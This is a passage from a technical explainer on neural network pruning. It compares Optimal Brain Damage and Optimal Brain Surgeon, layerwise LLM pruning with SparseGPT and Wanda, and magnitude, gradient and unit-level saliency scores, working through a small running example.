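$$\tfrac12\,w_Q^{T}\left([H^{-1}]_{QQ}\right)^{-1}w_Q ,$$

which is again 2.3 for connections 1 and 2. The formula gives the cost of a given set, but finding the best set would mean trying them all, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten weights out of a hundred. Ilin and Richtarik therefore select the weights with a simpler score and use the joint formula only to adjust the others.

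### Computing the inverse Hessian

Hassibi and Stork's procedure trains a reasonably large network to a minimum, computes $H^{-1}$, deletes the weight with the smallest saliency, and adjusts all the others. It then recomputes $H^{-1}$ and repeats, stopping when the smallest saliency is no longer much smaller than the current loss. In the running example the loss is zero, so this rule would stop the procedure immediately, but Hassibi and Stork allow other stopping rules.

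Inverting a table with millions of entries looks like the main obstacle. Their solution begins with the same simplification as the Levenberg-Marquardt approximation, which drops the terms that contain the network's remaining error. For a network with one output, let $X^{[k]}$ be the list of derivatives of that output with respect to every weight on example $k$. With $P$ examples, the Hessian is then

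$$H=\frac1P\sum_{k=1}^{P}X^{[k]}X^{[k]T}.$$

Each example adds one simple table, the products of all pairs of entries in its list. In the running example $X^{[k]}$ is just the three hidden outputs, so the sum gives their average products, as above. A standard formula of matrix algebra gives the effect of one such addition on the inverse directly:

$$H_{m+1}^{-1}=H_m^{-1}-\frac{H_m^{-1}X^{[m+1]}X^{[m+1]T}H_m^{-1}}{P+X^{[m+1]T}H_m^{-1}X^{[m+1]}},\qquad H_0^{-1}=\frac1\alpha I .$$

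Here $I$ is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $\alpha$ is a small constant between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$. One pass through the training data therefore produces the inverse Hessian without inverting a large table. The constant is needed because the Hessian has no inverse when a network has one output and more weights than training examples. It also slightly penalizes large weight changes, which helps keep them within the range where the quadratic approximation is reasonable.

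Dropping the error terms has a second justification. A heavily pruned network no longer matches its targets, so the dropped terms are no longer small. Hassibi and Stork argue that pruning should then keep the network close to its present outputs, in effect treating them as the targets, because the remaining error may be noise in the training data that the network is better off not learning.

The recursion takes a number of operations proportional to $Pn^2$ for $n$ weights. It also has to keep the whole inverse in memory, whereas Optimal Brain Damage needs only one number per weight. The inverse is symmetric, so storing about $n^2/2$ numbers is enough. That is 15 million numbers for a network of 5,546 weights, which was manageable, but it would be about 25 billion billion for a language model with seven billion weights.

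In their 1993 follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by keeping only the five directions in which the loss curves least. This cut the computation by a factor of ten, but pruning then left 28, 27 and 11 weights on three benchmark tasks, where the full method left 14, 16 and 4. Evidently, a few directions were not enough to capture the interactions that matter for pruning.

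### XOR, MONK's problems and NETtalk

In the first test, Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights to zero error on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They then chose one weight to delete by each of three methods: ranking by size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon. Each method picked a different weight. After Optimal Brain Surgeon's deletion, the network still had zero error without retraining. After either of the other deletions, it could not get back to zero error even with retraining. From other random starts, the simpler methods sometimes chose a correct weight, while Optimal Brain Surgeon always did. The paper does not give the number of starts, and a wrong choice is unusually harmful in a network this small because it has hardly any weights to spare.

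The three MONK's problems are artificial classification tasks from a competition between learning methods. Hassibi and Stork compared their results with those of the networks that had done best in that competition. Those networks had already been trained with weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero.

| Task | Weights before | Weights after | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
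|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 93.4% | 97.2% |

Accuracy was the same before and after pruning, without retraining. (The follow-up gives 16 weights for MONK 2.) The comparison is with unpruned networks, so it shows how many weights were unnecessary, but not that Optimal Brain Damage would have removed fewer.

The largest test was on NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce written English. The original 1987 version had 18,000 weights. Hassibi and Stork started with a smaller version of 5,546 weights, pruned it to 2,438, retrained it, and pruned it again to 1,560. The final network had 72% fewer weights than the one they started with, and its error on test data was about 11% lower, down from 5,259 to 4,701. As before, they compared the pruned network only with the starting one, but this time the procedure included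 retraining.

Hassibi and Stork attribute their method's success to the large off-diagonal entries in the Hessians. To their surprise, every problem they investigated had many that were as large as the diagonal entries. This seems to conflict with the finding of Elsayed and colleagues that the diagonal dominates, although their tables concern units' totals rather than weights. The running example suggests that both observations can hold. Its diagonal accounts for 0.74 of the size of the whole table by Elsayed and colleagues' measure, well within the range they found in a trained network, but including the other entries moves connection 3 from first place to last.

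### Test error and retraining

The 1993 follow-up compared the two methods directly. Hassibi and colleagues trained a network with 64 weights to separate two classes of random points that overlapped so much that the network could not avoid a substantial error. They used 1,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing. They deleted one weight at a time. After each deletion, they retrained the network pruned by Optimal Brain Damage for 60 rounds, while the one pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon got only the adjustment from the formula.

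After the first few deletions, the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon had a lower training error than the other network until it had lost 24 weights. The contrast was greater on test data, where its error fell steadily until it had lost 22 weights, while the other network's error moved erratically and rose on average.

Hassibi and colleagues attribute the second result to retraining. They argue that on noisy data, each round of retraining lets the network fit the noise again, which works against the purpose of pruning. The formula avoids this because it adjusts the remaining weights to preserve the network's current outputs rather than to match the noisy targets. This explanation is plausible, but the two procedures differed both in which weights they deleted and in how they adjusted the rest. Retraining a network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon would have separated the two effects,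 but Hassibi and colleagues don't report doing this.

They also pruned a network whose training they had stopped early, at the lowest test error, a common way to avoid fitting noise. Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced the test error further, reaching its lowest value after 17 deletions, while Optimal Brain Damage did not consistently reduce it. Because the same test data determined the stopping point, the absolute error is probably somewhat too low. A 65-weight network that controlled a voltage in a photocopier had an error of 0.0124 before pruning. With 34 weights left, the error was 0.012 under Optimal Brain Surgeon and 0.023 under Optimal Brain Damage with retraining.

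### Pruning language models one layer at a time

Current methods apply the formula to language models with billions of weights by minimizing the change in each layer's outputs on a small sample of text, rather than the loss of the whole model. For a layer that multiplies its inputs $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, they minimize the squared difference between $WX$ and $\hat W X$, where $\hat W$ is the pruned matrix.

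The squared difference is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the formula is exact for each deletion, as Frantar and Alistarh (2023) point out in *SparseGPT*. The Hessian depends only on the inputs, which all the consumers in the layer share, so they can all use the same one. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 consumers has nearly 17 million weights, and their full Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries. The shared Hessian has only about 17 million. The running example is a small version of this layer, with three inputs and one consumer.

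Each consumer still needs its own inverse for the surviving weights, because each loses different weights. Frantar and Alistarh's SparseGPT avoids this by going through the inputs in a fixed order, from left to right. It deletes the selected weights on each input and compensates only with weights further to the right. All consumers then have the same set of adjustable weights at every step, so they can share one sequence of inverses. In 2023, SparseGPT removed 50% to 60% of the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters in under four and a half hours, with little loss of accuracy.

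A drawback of the fixed order is that weights near the right-hand end have few others left to compensate for them. *ROSE* (Su and Wang, 2026) moves the groups of weights with the largest expected errors to the front. The paper measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, on a model with eight billion parameters. The model's perplexity before pruning was 6.14.

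| Weights removed | No adjustment | Adjustment, original order | Adjustment, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23.34 | 15.23 | 15.50 |
| 70% | 123.78 | 40.48 | 40.29 |
| 80% | 986.97 | 203.45 | 172.14 |

The new order helps only when most of the weights are removed, and even then the model is badly damaged. Adjusting the surviving weights makes a much larger difference. The column without this adjustment shows Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input and leaves the surviving weights unchanged. They note that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's if only the diagonal of the Hessian is kept. Ilin and Richtarik therefore describe Wanda as related to SparseGPT in the way that Optimal Brain Damage is related to Optimal Brain Surgeon. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) ranks the approximations in the same way.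 Pruning by weight size ignores the correlations between inputs, Wanda uses only the diagonal of their matrix, and SparseGPT uses the whole matrix. Sun and colleagues report that their score can be 300 times faster to compute, but in Su and Wang's timings of a whole seven-billion-parameter model, Wanda took 1.75 minutes and SparseGPT took 4.76.

SparseGPT and Wanda delete different weights, and only SparseGPT adjusts the rest. *OPTIMA* (Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the adjustment by letting another method choose which weights to delete, then solving for the best values of those that remain. With half the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model removed, this raised Wanda's average accuracy on six tests from 55.70% to 56.70%, compared with 63.89% for the unpruned model. When SparseGPT chose the weights, its own approximate adjustment and the exact one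 both gave 57.02%. The exact solution took 40 hours on one processor, so the approximation seems good enough at this level of pruning. *SARATHI* (2026) also uses the formula only to adjust the remaining weights, after a different rule has chosen which to remove.

The adjustment can matter far more on harder tests. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) removed two of every four consecutive weights from the feed-forward layers of a 32-billion-parameter model. On four benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and instruction following, the model's average score fell from 71.68 to 60.27 with SparseGPT and to 18.96 with Wanda.

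The same paper suggests that these saliencies can rank hidden units poorly. Lee and colleagues protected some hidden units from pruning and removed a quarter of all the weights, taking them only from the other units. When they chose the protected units with a Wanda-style score, the model's average was 70.76. When they combined the inverse-Hessian scores of each unit's connections instead, it was 27.79. They suspect, but did not test, that the inverse-Hessian score fails here because it assumes that other weights will adjust. The running example shows how that could happen. Units 1 and 2 get the lowest scores because each can compensate for the loss of the other, so a rule that protects the highest-scoring unit allows both to be pruned. Even with the Wanda-style score, the average dropped to 28.50 if the protected units stayed in their original places, where SparseGPT could make less use of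 them for compensation.

The formula may now be used more for rounding weights than for deleting them. Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer digits, and the same mathematics can adjust the remaining weights to make up for a rounding error. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), most of the leading rounding algorithms for weights descend from Optimal Brain Surgeon. Meanwhile, vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?* states that LLM Compressor, a widely used tool, has dropped support for sparse models for "lack of hardware support and user interest".

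Compensation within each layer also reaches a limit when very few weights are left. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) removed 90% of the weights from a seven-billion-parameter model whose perplexity had been 5.47. Pruning with SparseGPT raised the perplexity to 1,369. Training the pruned model afterwards brought it down to 30.67, and their gradual method, which alternates between deleting weights and training in 32 stages, reached 20.98. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the loss of the whole model, which used 32,768 passages of text in both cases, compared with 128 for SparseGPT. The gradual method ranks each weight by its size times the average absolute derivative of the loss. It uses derivatives that backpropagation already computes during training and doesn't need a Hessian.

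## Scoring a connection by its size or its gradient

Many pruning methods use no second derivatives. The score that takes the least computation is the weight's size, or absolute value, which requires neither data nor a pass through the network. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) trace pruning by size back to 1989 and describe its return in 2015 as one of several rediscoveries of old methods.

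### Weight size

A connection passes on its weight times its input, so a small weight has little effect unless the input is large. At a minimum of the error, for a linear consumer with squared error, ranking connections by size gives the same order as ranking them by how much their deletion would raise the error, provided all the inputs have the same average square. Units 1 and 2 in the running example meet this condition, and ranking by size puts their connections in the right order. Unit 3's output is five times smaller, so ranking by size wrongly selects connection 1 for deletion, which raises the error by 0.5, instead of connection 3, which would raise it by 0.18.

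The mistake depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose unit 3 is linear. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by five and dividing its outgoing weight by five leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The unit now outputs +1 or −1, and its outgoing weight is 0.6, the smallest of the three. Deleting that connection would still raise the loss by 0.18, but choosing by size now picks the right connection. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) makes the related objection that normalization layers in modern networks change the scale of the weights and so disturb any score that depends on it. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) describes size as the correct geometric measure "evaluated in the wrong metric". One way to correct for scale is to multiply the size of each weight by the size of its input, as Wanda does.

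Weight decay can also bring sizes into line with deletion costs. It adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ per weight to the loss that training minimizes. At the minimum of the sum, the slope of the original loss is $g=-\lambda w$ instead of zero. Keeping the slope in the expansion behind Optimal Brain Damage, and assuming a quadratic loss, the deletion cost is

$$-g\,w+\tfrac12 h\,w^2=\left(\lambda+\tfrac12 h\right)w^2 .$$

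The larger $\lambda$ is compared with the curvatures, the closer this comes to a ranking by size. In the running example with $\lambda=0.1$, the weights settle at about 0.995, 1.095 and 0.857. The third has shrunk most because the loss curves least along it. It is now the smallest weight, and deleting it also does the least damage, 0.088 compared with 0.594 and 0.719 for the other two. Laurent and colleagues note that nearly everyone now trains with weight decay, which may partly explain why such a crude score works as well as it does.

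### The slope of the loss

Training already computes the slope $g$ for every weight, so a score based on it costs almost nothing extra. Deleting a weight changes it by $-w$, and the first term of the Taylor expansion gives

$$C\approx -g\,w .$$

This amounts to following the tangent to the loss from the current weight to a weight of zero. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr get the same product by multiplying each weight by a factor $c$ that is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent. The derivative of the loss with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ is $g\,w$.

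The score $-gw$ is positive when $g$ and $w$ have opposite signs, which is when gradient descent is making the weight larger in magnitude. It therefore depends heavily on how far training has got. Suppose a weight starts near zero and moves towards its best value on a curve of constant curvature, while the other weights stay fixed. The score is 95% of the deletion cost a tenth of the way there and 67% halfway. It falls to zero when the weight reaches its best value, although the deletion cost is then at its highest. The missing part is always $\tfrac12 hw^2$, which is the saliency that Optimal Brain Damage uses after dropping the gradient term.

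At a minimum of the average loss, the slope with respect to each weight is zero. That slope is the average of the slopes on the individual examples, so the average of $-gw$ is zero for every weight, however important. The individual slopes can still be nonzero, because positive and negative slopes cancel in the average. Averaging their absolute values prevents this.

The running example needs a small change to show this, because its network fits every example perfectly and even the individual slopes are zero. We can use two copies of the training set, with every target raised by 0.1 in one copy and lowered by 0.1 in the other. The best weights and the increase in error from deleting each connection stay the same, but the prediction is now always off by 0.1.

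| Connection | Average of $-gw$ | Average of $\lvert gw\rvert$ | Average of $g^2$ | Deletion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 0.18 |

The average absolute value puts the connections in the right order. On each example it equals the size of the error times $|w_ih_i|$, which is the amount deletion would remove from the prediction. However, it is useless as an estimate of how much deletion would raise the loss, because halving the noise in the targets would halve all three scores without changing that increase. It can also misrank connections to different output units. If one output has errors ten times as large as another's, its connections get ten times the score even when deleting them would raise the loss by the same amount. The score measures how strongly individual examples pull on a connection, and it no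 longer distinguishes helpful connections from harmful ones.

*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* justifies the absolute value on similar grounds. After training, the signed product averages to zero but still varies, and if it is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Ranking by absolute change gave more accurate pruned networks than ranking by signed change. The gradient score was also 30 times faster to compute than the paper's implementation of Optimal Brain Damage, though a better one would narrow the gap considerably.

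It matters whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging. Averaging the slopes over a whole training set before taking the absolute value still gives zero at a minimum of the loss. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr do average first, over a single batch of about 100 examples, but they prune before training, when the slopes do not yet cancel. Blalock and colleagues regard this score as a reinvention of Mozer and Smolensky's. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr had already argued that the older score was signed and so was used to find parts whose removal does least harm, whereas theirs is used to find connections with a strong influence in either direction.

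Squaring the slopes also stops them from cancelling. In the table, the average squared slope is the curvature times the squared error of 0.01, so multiplying it by $w^2$ would reproduce the ranking of Optimal Brain Damage. Without that factor, the squared slope cannot distinguish connection 1 from connection 2. *Fishing For Cheap And Efficient Pruners At Initialization* (2025) points out that squared slopes strictly match curvature only in a converged network that maximizes the likelihood of its data, though it reports competitive results from using them before convergence.

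Elsayed and Mahmood compared these scores with the exact change in loss from deleting each connection while a small ReLU network was learning. At every step they computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. The score that uses both slope and curvature agreed best throughout. The signed score $-gw$ agreed less well once learning levelled off, as expected when the slope approaches zero. The squared slope improved over time but stayed below $-gw$. Weight size correlated only weakly with the change in loss, and the correlation shrank as training went on.

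### Karnin's running total

The gradient of the error with respect to a connection's weight may vanish by the end of training, but it is not zero earlier. Karnin (1990), in *A simple procedure for pruning back-propagation trained neural networks*, therefore adds up the gradients during training and ranks the connections by the totals.

Urolagin, Prema and colleagues (2012), in *Multilayer Feed-Forward Artificial Neural Network Integrated with Sensitivity Based Connection Pruning Method*, retrace the derivation. If a weight ends training at $w^f$, its deletion cost is the sum of all the small changes in loss between there and zero:

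$$L(0)-L(w^f)=-\int_0^{w^f}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,dw .$$

Computing this exactly would mean moving one weight while the others stay at their final values. Training follows a different path, on which every weight moves at once and the weight in question starts at some small random value $w^i$. Karnin uses the training path anyway, because its slopes are already available:

$$\hat S=-\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}(n)\,\Delta w(n)\;\frac{w^f}{w^f-w^i}.$$

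Here $\Delta w(n)$ is the change in the weight at step $n$, and the fraction scales the result from the distance the weight moved to its full distance from zero. With plain gradient descent, each product in the sum is $-[\Delta w(n)]^2/\alpha$, so a program only has to add up the squared weight changes. Reed and Marks (1999) add in *Neural Smithing* that training with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, requires the general formula.

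If all three weights in the original running example start at zero and training uses very small steps, Karnin's scores are 1.13, 1.17 and 0.18. They rank the connections correctly, and the score for connection 3 exactly equals the increase in loss from deleting it. The other two scores are too high. They add up to 2.3, the increase in loss from deleting both connections at once, which the method splits almost equally between two units that learned together. All three scores add up to 2.48, the loss at the start. With this starting point, the method divides the total improvement among the connections instead of measuring how much the loss would rise without each one.

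The fraction can cause problems when a weight ends near where it started. A weight that goes from 0.10 to 0.11 has its total multiplied by 11, and one that returns to its starting value causes a division by zero. When training uses one example at a time, noisy updates keep moving a weight back and forth after it has reached its best value, and every squared change adds to the total. On changing data, the total would also include credit for tasks that ended long ago.

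Urolagin and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits with a network of 35 hidden units, deleting every connection that scored below a fixed threshold after each 1,000 rounds of training. The first deletion removed 82 connections with hardly any effect. The fourth, at the highest threshold, removed 61 and cut accuracy on the training set to 52%. After another 1,000 rounds and a final deletion, training accuracy was 97%. On test digits, the network pruned at the middle threshold ended at 80.3%, compared with 77.1% for an unpruned one, but the other two thresholds gave 78.0% and 76.6%. The experiment tested no other score, so it does not show whether Karnin's is a good way to choose connections.

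### Deleting connections at random

One can also measure the effect of deletion without derivatives, at a fraction of the cost of testing every connection. Shah (2023), in *Greedy Pruning for Continually Adapting Networks*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, proposes a "dropout pruner" for this. For each example, it runs the network once as usual and once with a small random share of the weights temporarily at zero. It then updates the score $u_i$ of every weight in that share:

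$$u_i\leftarrow \beta\,u_i+(1-\beta)\,\bigl|\hat y-\hat y'\bigr| ,$$

where $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the two predictions and $\beta$, a number just below 1, determines how slowly old measurements fade. The other scores stay as they are. This takes two forward passes per example. It does not need the target, because it measures the change in the output and not in the loss, so it treats a change for the better as damage.

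The saving makes the scores noisier, because every weight in the random share is scored by the effect of removing all of them. In the running example, removing one connection at a time changes the output by 1, 1.2 and 0.6. Removing a random pair each time gives average scores of 1.55, 1.65 and 1.1. The order stays the same, but connection 3's score almost doubles because it includes the effect of the other connection in each pair, and the differences between the connections are relatively smaller.

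Shah tested the dropout pruner on networks that classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Each had four hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and about 5,500 weights. Shah froze 50 trained networks and deleted one weight from each every 10,000 examples until 500 were left. The other methods ranked weights by size, by a running average of $|gw|$, by a running average of the absolute input times the weight, or at random. The dropout pruner did worse than these methods at first, but once about 65% of the weights had been deleted, its networks had significantly lower errors than any of the others.

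Giving every method 20 million examples to form estimates before the first deletion helped the dropout pruner at the start, but it still fell behind in the middle. When Shah deleted a weight every 100 examples instead, the dropout pruner was much worse than the others until late in the process, and the gradient score did best. The dropout pruner did worse because the fast schedule gave it fewer tests of each weight. If the random share is 1%, each weight takes part in a test about once per 100 examples, or about 100 times between deletions on the slow schedule and once on the fast schedule. With eight extra forward passes per example instead of one, the dropout pruner nearly caught up with the best method. Shah recommends it for slow pruning and the gradient score for fast pruning.

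These networks had a single output and did not learn during pruning. In a network that is still learning, each weight's effect would change while it was being estimated.

### Comparing the scores

Outside such controlled tests, it is hard to tell which score prunes best. Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 papers, including those on Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The papers reported results on 195 combinations of dataset and network, the most common of which appeared in only 22 papers. Later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones. The review found consistent evidence that pruning by size can shrink networks substantially without loss of accuracy, and that many methods beat random deletion when they remove a large share of the weights.

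Blalock and colleagues also warn that papers use different schedules for pruning and retraining, so a better result may have little to do with the score. The selection rule matters as well. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, sampling the connections to keep according to their size averaged 0.856 on the paper's performance measure over eight tasks. Simply keeping the largest connections averaged 0.689 and did worse on every task.

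Scoring hidden units by the size of their weights alone can badly damage a language model when the lowest-ranked units are removed. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) compared four ways of scoring a unit from its incoming weights, none of which takes the unit's inputs into account. It removed the lowest-ranked 10% of units from a model with about a billion parameters. With three of the scores, including the standard one based on the sum of squared weights, perplexity rose by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The fourth score, which adds the largest weight to the absolute value of the most negative one, avoided this collapse.

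Laurent and colleagues compared size, gradient and curvature most directly, because they used the same code and retraining for all of them. The table shows how many percentage points pruning by each score added to the error on held-out images, before and after retraining. Each figure is the best over several pruning schedules and penalties on large weights. "Gradient" is $|gw|$ with the slope $g$ averaged over examples first, and the last column adds the curvature term to it.

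| Network, share of weights removed | Retraining | Size | Optimal Brain Damage | Gradient | Gradient and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 98.85% | before | 72.1 | 64.9 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| | after | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| VGG11, 95.6% | before | 56.2 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| | after | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| PreActResNet18, 95.6% | before | 74.1 | 49.1 | 26.8 | 21.5 |
| | after | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

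Before retraining, the gradient score is far better than size and also beats Optimal Brain Damage, even though it vanishes at a minimum. Laurent and colleagues made many small deletions and retrained only at the end, so the networks left the minimum after the first deletion. From then on the slopes were not zero, contrary to what Optimal Brain Damage assumes. Adding the curvature to the gradient helped only a little.

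Rankings also change as pruning proceeds. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, added up $|gw|$ over whole groups of weights in language models, removed the lowest-ranked groups, and scored the remaining groups again. The rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.95 to 0.98 after they removed 10%, and 0.69 to 0.77 after 50%. The highest and lowest ranks were the most stable. Scoring by squared slopes gave the same pattern.

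### How retraining hides the differences

The large gaps in Laurent and colleagues' table almost disappear after retraining. On the two larger networks, the difference in training loss between pruning by size and the best alternative was gone after one pass through the training data. The increase in loss just after pruning also predicted the final error poorly, with rank correlations of 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for PreActResNet18. The correlation was higher for the digit classifier, at 0.67.

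The running example shows how this can happen. Pruning by size deletes connection 1 and gives a loss of 0.095 after retraining, while pruning by deletion cost deletes connection 3 and gives 0.18. Before retraining, deleting connection 1 was the worse choice. The reversal is partly luck, since rescaling unit 3 would have led both methods to delete the same connection. But the final loss depends on how well the surviving units can work with new weights, which neither score measures.

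Differences between scores also depend on the share of weights removed. When Laurent and colleagues removed 89.3% of VGG11's weights, the network had enough left to recover its original performance after retraining. When they removed 98.6%, the network guessed at random whichever score they used, so differences between scores can show up only somewhere between these two levels.

Salim and colleagues found something similar when they varied the loss used to compute their gradient score. They pruned using the gradient of one of two losses, then retrained on the same loss or the other. Results averaged 0.387 when the losses matched and 0.393 when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

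Retraining cannot make up for every choice of which weights to delete. When Laurent and colleagues deleted weights at random, the retrained digit classifier still got 47% of its images wrong, and the two larger networks still got 90% wrong, the error rate expected from random guessing among ten classes.

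## Scoring a whole hidden unit

Replacing a hidden unit removes all of its outgoing connections, so connection scores help choose which unit to replace only if they can be combined into a score for the whole unit. Elsayed and Mahmood estimate how much deleting a unit would increase the loss by adding up the scores of its outgoing connections. How well this works depends on where the unit is in the network.

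### Adding up the outgoing connections

In the last hidden layer, with linear output units and squared error, the sum is exact at a minimum. Suppose unit $i$ sends its output $h_i$ to output unit $k$ through the weight $v_{ki}$, and let $e_k$ be the prediction at that output minus its target. Deleting the unit changes each error from $e_k$ to $e_k - v_{ki}h_i$. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, averaged over the examples, the deletion cost is

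$$C_i=\tfrac12\sum_k\overline{(e_k-v_{ki}h_i)^2-e_k^2}=\sum_k\left(-v_{ki}\,\overline{e_kh_i}+\tfrac12\,v_{ki}^2\,\overline{h_i^2}\right).$$

The average of $e_kh_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $v_{ki}$, so it is zero at a minimum. The other term is the connection's saliency under Optimal Brain Damage. Each weight feeds a separate output with its own squared error, so no term contains two of the weights, and the diagonal approximation is exact. For example, if a unit outputs +1 or −1 and feeds two outputs with weights 1 and 2, the saliencies are 0.5 and 2, and deleting the unit raises the loss by their sum, 2.5.

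This no longer holds if the outputs share a loss that depends on their combination. Classifiers usually apply a softmax function, which turns the output totals into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the totals. If a unit adds the same amount to every total, deleting it doesn't change the probabilities or the loss. But deleting just one of its connections to the outputs does change the probabilities, so the connections' individual scores can all be positive.

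Deeper in a network, the same problem arises even with squared error. Suppose a unit A outputs +1 or −1 and feeds two linear units, B and C, with a weight of 1 each. B feeds the network's single linear output with weight 1, and C feeds it with weight −1. B and C also have other inputs, and the network fits every target exactly. Deleting the connection from A to B puts the prediction off by 1 and raises the loss by 0.5. Deleting the connection from A to C also raises the loss by 0.5, so the two connections' scores add up to 1. But deleting A changes B and C by equal amounts, which cancel at the output, so the loss stays at zero.

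If C's outgoing weight were +1, the two effects would reinforce each other. The saliencies would still add up to 1, but deleting A would raise the loss by 2. With $n$ consumers whose effects are equal and in the same direction, the summed saliencies underestimate the increase in loss by a factor of $n$.

Elsayed and Mahmood also derive a score directly from the unit's output, using its slope and curvature. The exact curvature for unit A is zero, as it should be. But they compute curvatures with the diagonal backward rule, which gives a curvature of 2 and a score of 1, the same wrong score as before.

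Slopes work better if they keep their signs. On an example with error $e$, the products of weight and slope for A's two connections are $eh$ and $-eh$, which correctly sum to zero. Squaring the products or taking their absolute values before adding them prevents this cancellation. Molchanov and colleagues considered both the square of the sum and the sum of the squares. They found that the square of the sum agreed very poorly with measured importance for large groups of weights, because the averaged gradients tend to zero as training converges. They therefore usually summed the squares when computing a unit's score from its weights.

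### Counting the same loss twice

Adding the scores of a unit's incoming connections to those of its outgoing connections counts the same loss twice, because silencing the unit through its inputs or through its outputs has the same effect. Suppose unit 1 in the running example is linear and has one incoming connection of weight 1, which carries +1 or −1. Deleting either the incoming or the outgoing connection raises the loss by 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, but removing the unit raises the loss by only 0.5.

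Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, proved a general version for the product of weight and slope. For linear and ReLU units,

$$\sum_{\text{incoming}}w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\sum_{\text{outgoing}}w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where the incoming sum includes the unit's bias. The reason is simple. Raising all the incoming weights and the bias by 1% raises the unit's output by 1%, and its consumers receive exactly what they would if the outgoing weights had risen by 1% instead. Elsayed and Mahmood extended the result to scores that include curvature. Their proof needs a function that outputs zero when its input is zero, and it ignores derivatives above second order and most interactions between weights.

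If the two sums were equal for every unit, adding them would double every score and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when the sums differ, for example when a program takes absolute values before adding. The incoming sum may also measure something other than the effect of removing the unit, because a unit that loses its incoming connections but keeps its bias still outputs a constant. Reed and Marks point out that the biases of the units receiving that constant then need adjusting.

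Tanaka and colleagues' result also complicates comparisons between layers. In a network without biases, the signed scores add up to the same total in every layer, so a layer with 1,000 units has an average unit score one-tenth that of a layer with 100. They used this to explain why pruning by gradient scores can make a network untrainable by deleting an entire large layer while other layers still have connections that could be removed. They showed that recomputing positive scores over many small rounds of deletion avoids the problem.

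### Mozer and Smolensky's gate

Mozer and Smolensky rejected the size of a unit's outgoing weights as a measure of its importance, partly because the effects of those connections might cancel. They imagined a gate $\alpha_i$ on each unit, which multiplies its output before it reaches the consumers:

$$x_j=f\Bigl(\sum_i w_{ji}\,\alpha_i\,x_i\Bigr).$$

With $\alpha_i=1$ the unit works normally, and with $\alpha_i=0$ it has no influence. They called the deletion cost the unit's relevance. To avoid a separate pass for every unit, they extended the slope at 1 in a straight line to 0:

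$$\rho_i=E(\alpha_i=0)-E(\alpha_i=1)\approx-\frac{\partial E}{\partial\alpha_i}\bigg|_{\alpha_i=1}.$$

The gate always stays at 1, so it exists only in the calculation. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the error with respect to the gate, which equals the sum, over the unit's outgoing connections, of each weight times the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Because this derivative fluctuated strongly during training, Mozer and Smolensky used a running average that gave 80% weight to the old estimate and 20% to the new derivative.

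They trained their networks with squared error but computed relevance from the absolute difference between output and target, which they called the linear error. The slope of the squared error shrinks in proportion to the error, so every unit's relevance is close to zero once the network has almost learned its task. The slope of the absolute error stays the same size however small the error is.

In the running example, suppose training stops when all three outgoing weights are at 99% of their best values, so every prediction is 1% too small in magnitude. The table compares each slope estimate with the actual effect of deletion on the same error measure.

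| Hidden unit | Half squared error: estimate | Half squared error: actual | Absolute error: estimate | Absolute error: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.511 | 0.941 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.731 | 1.129 | 1.188 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.180 | 0.030 | 0.579 |

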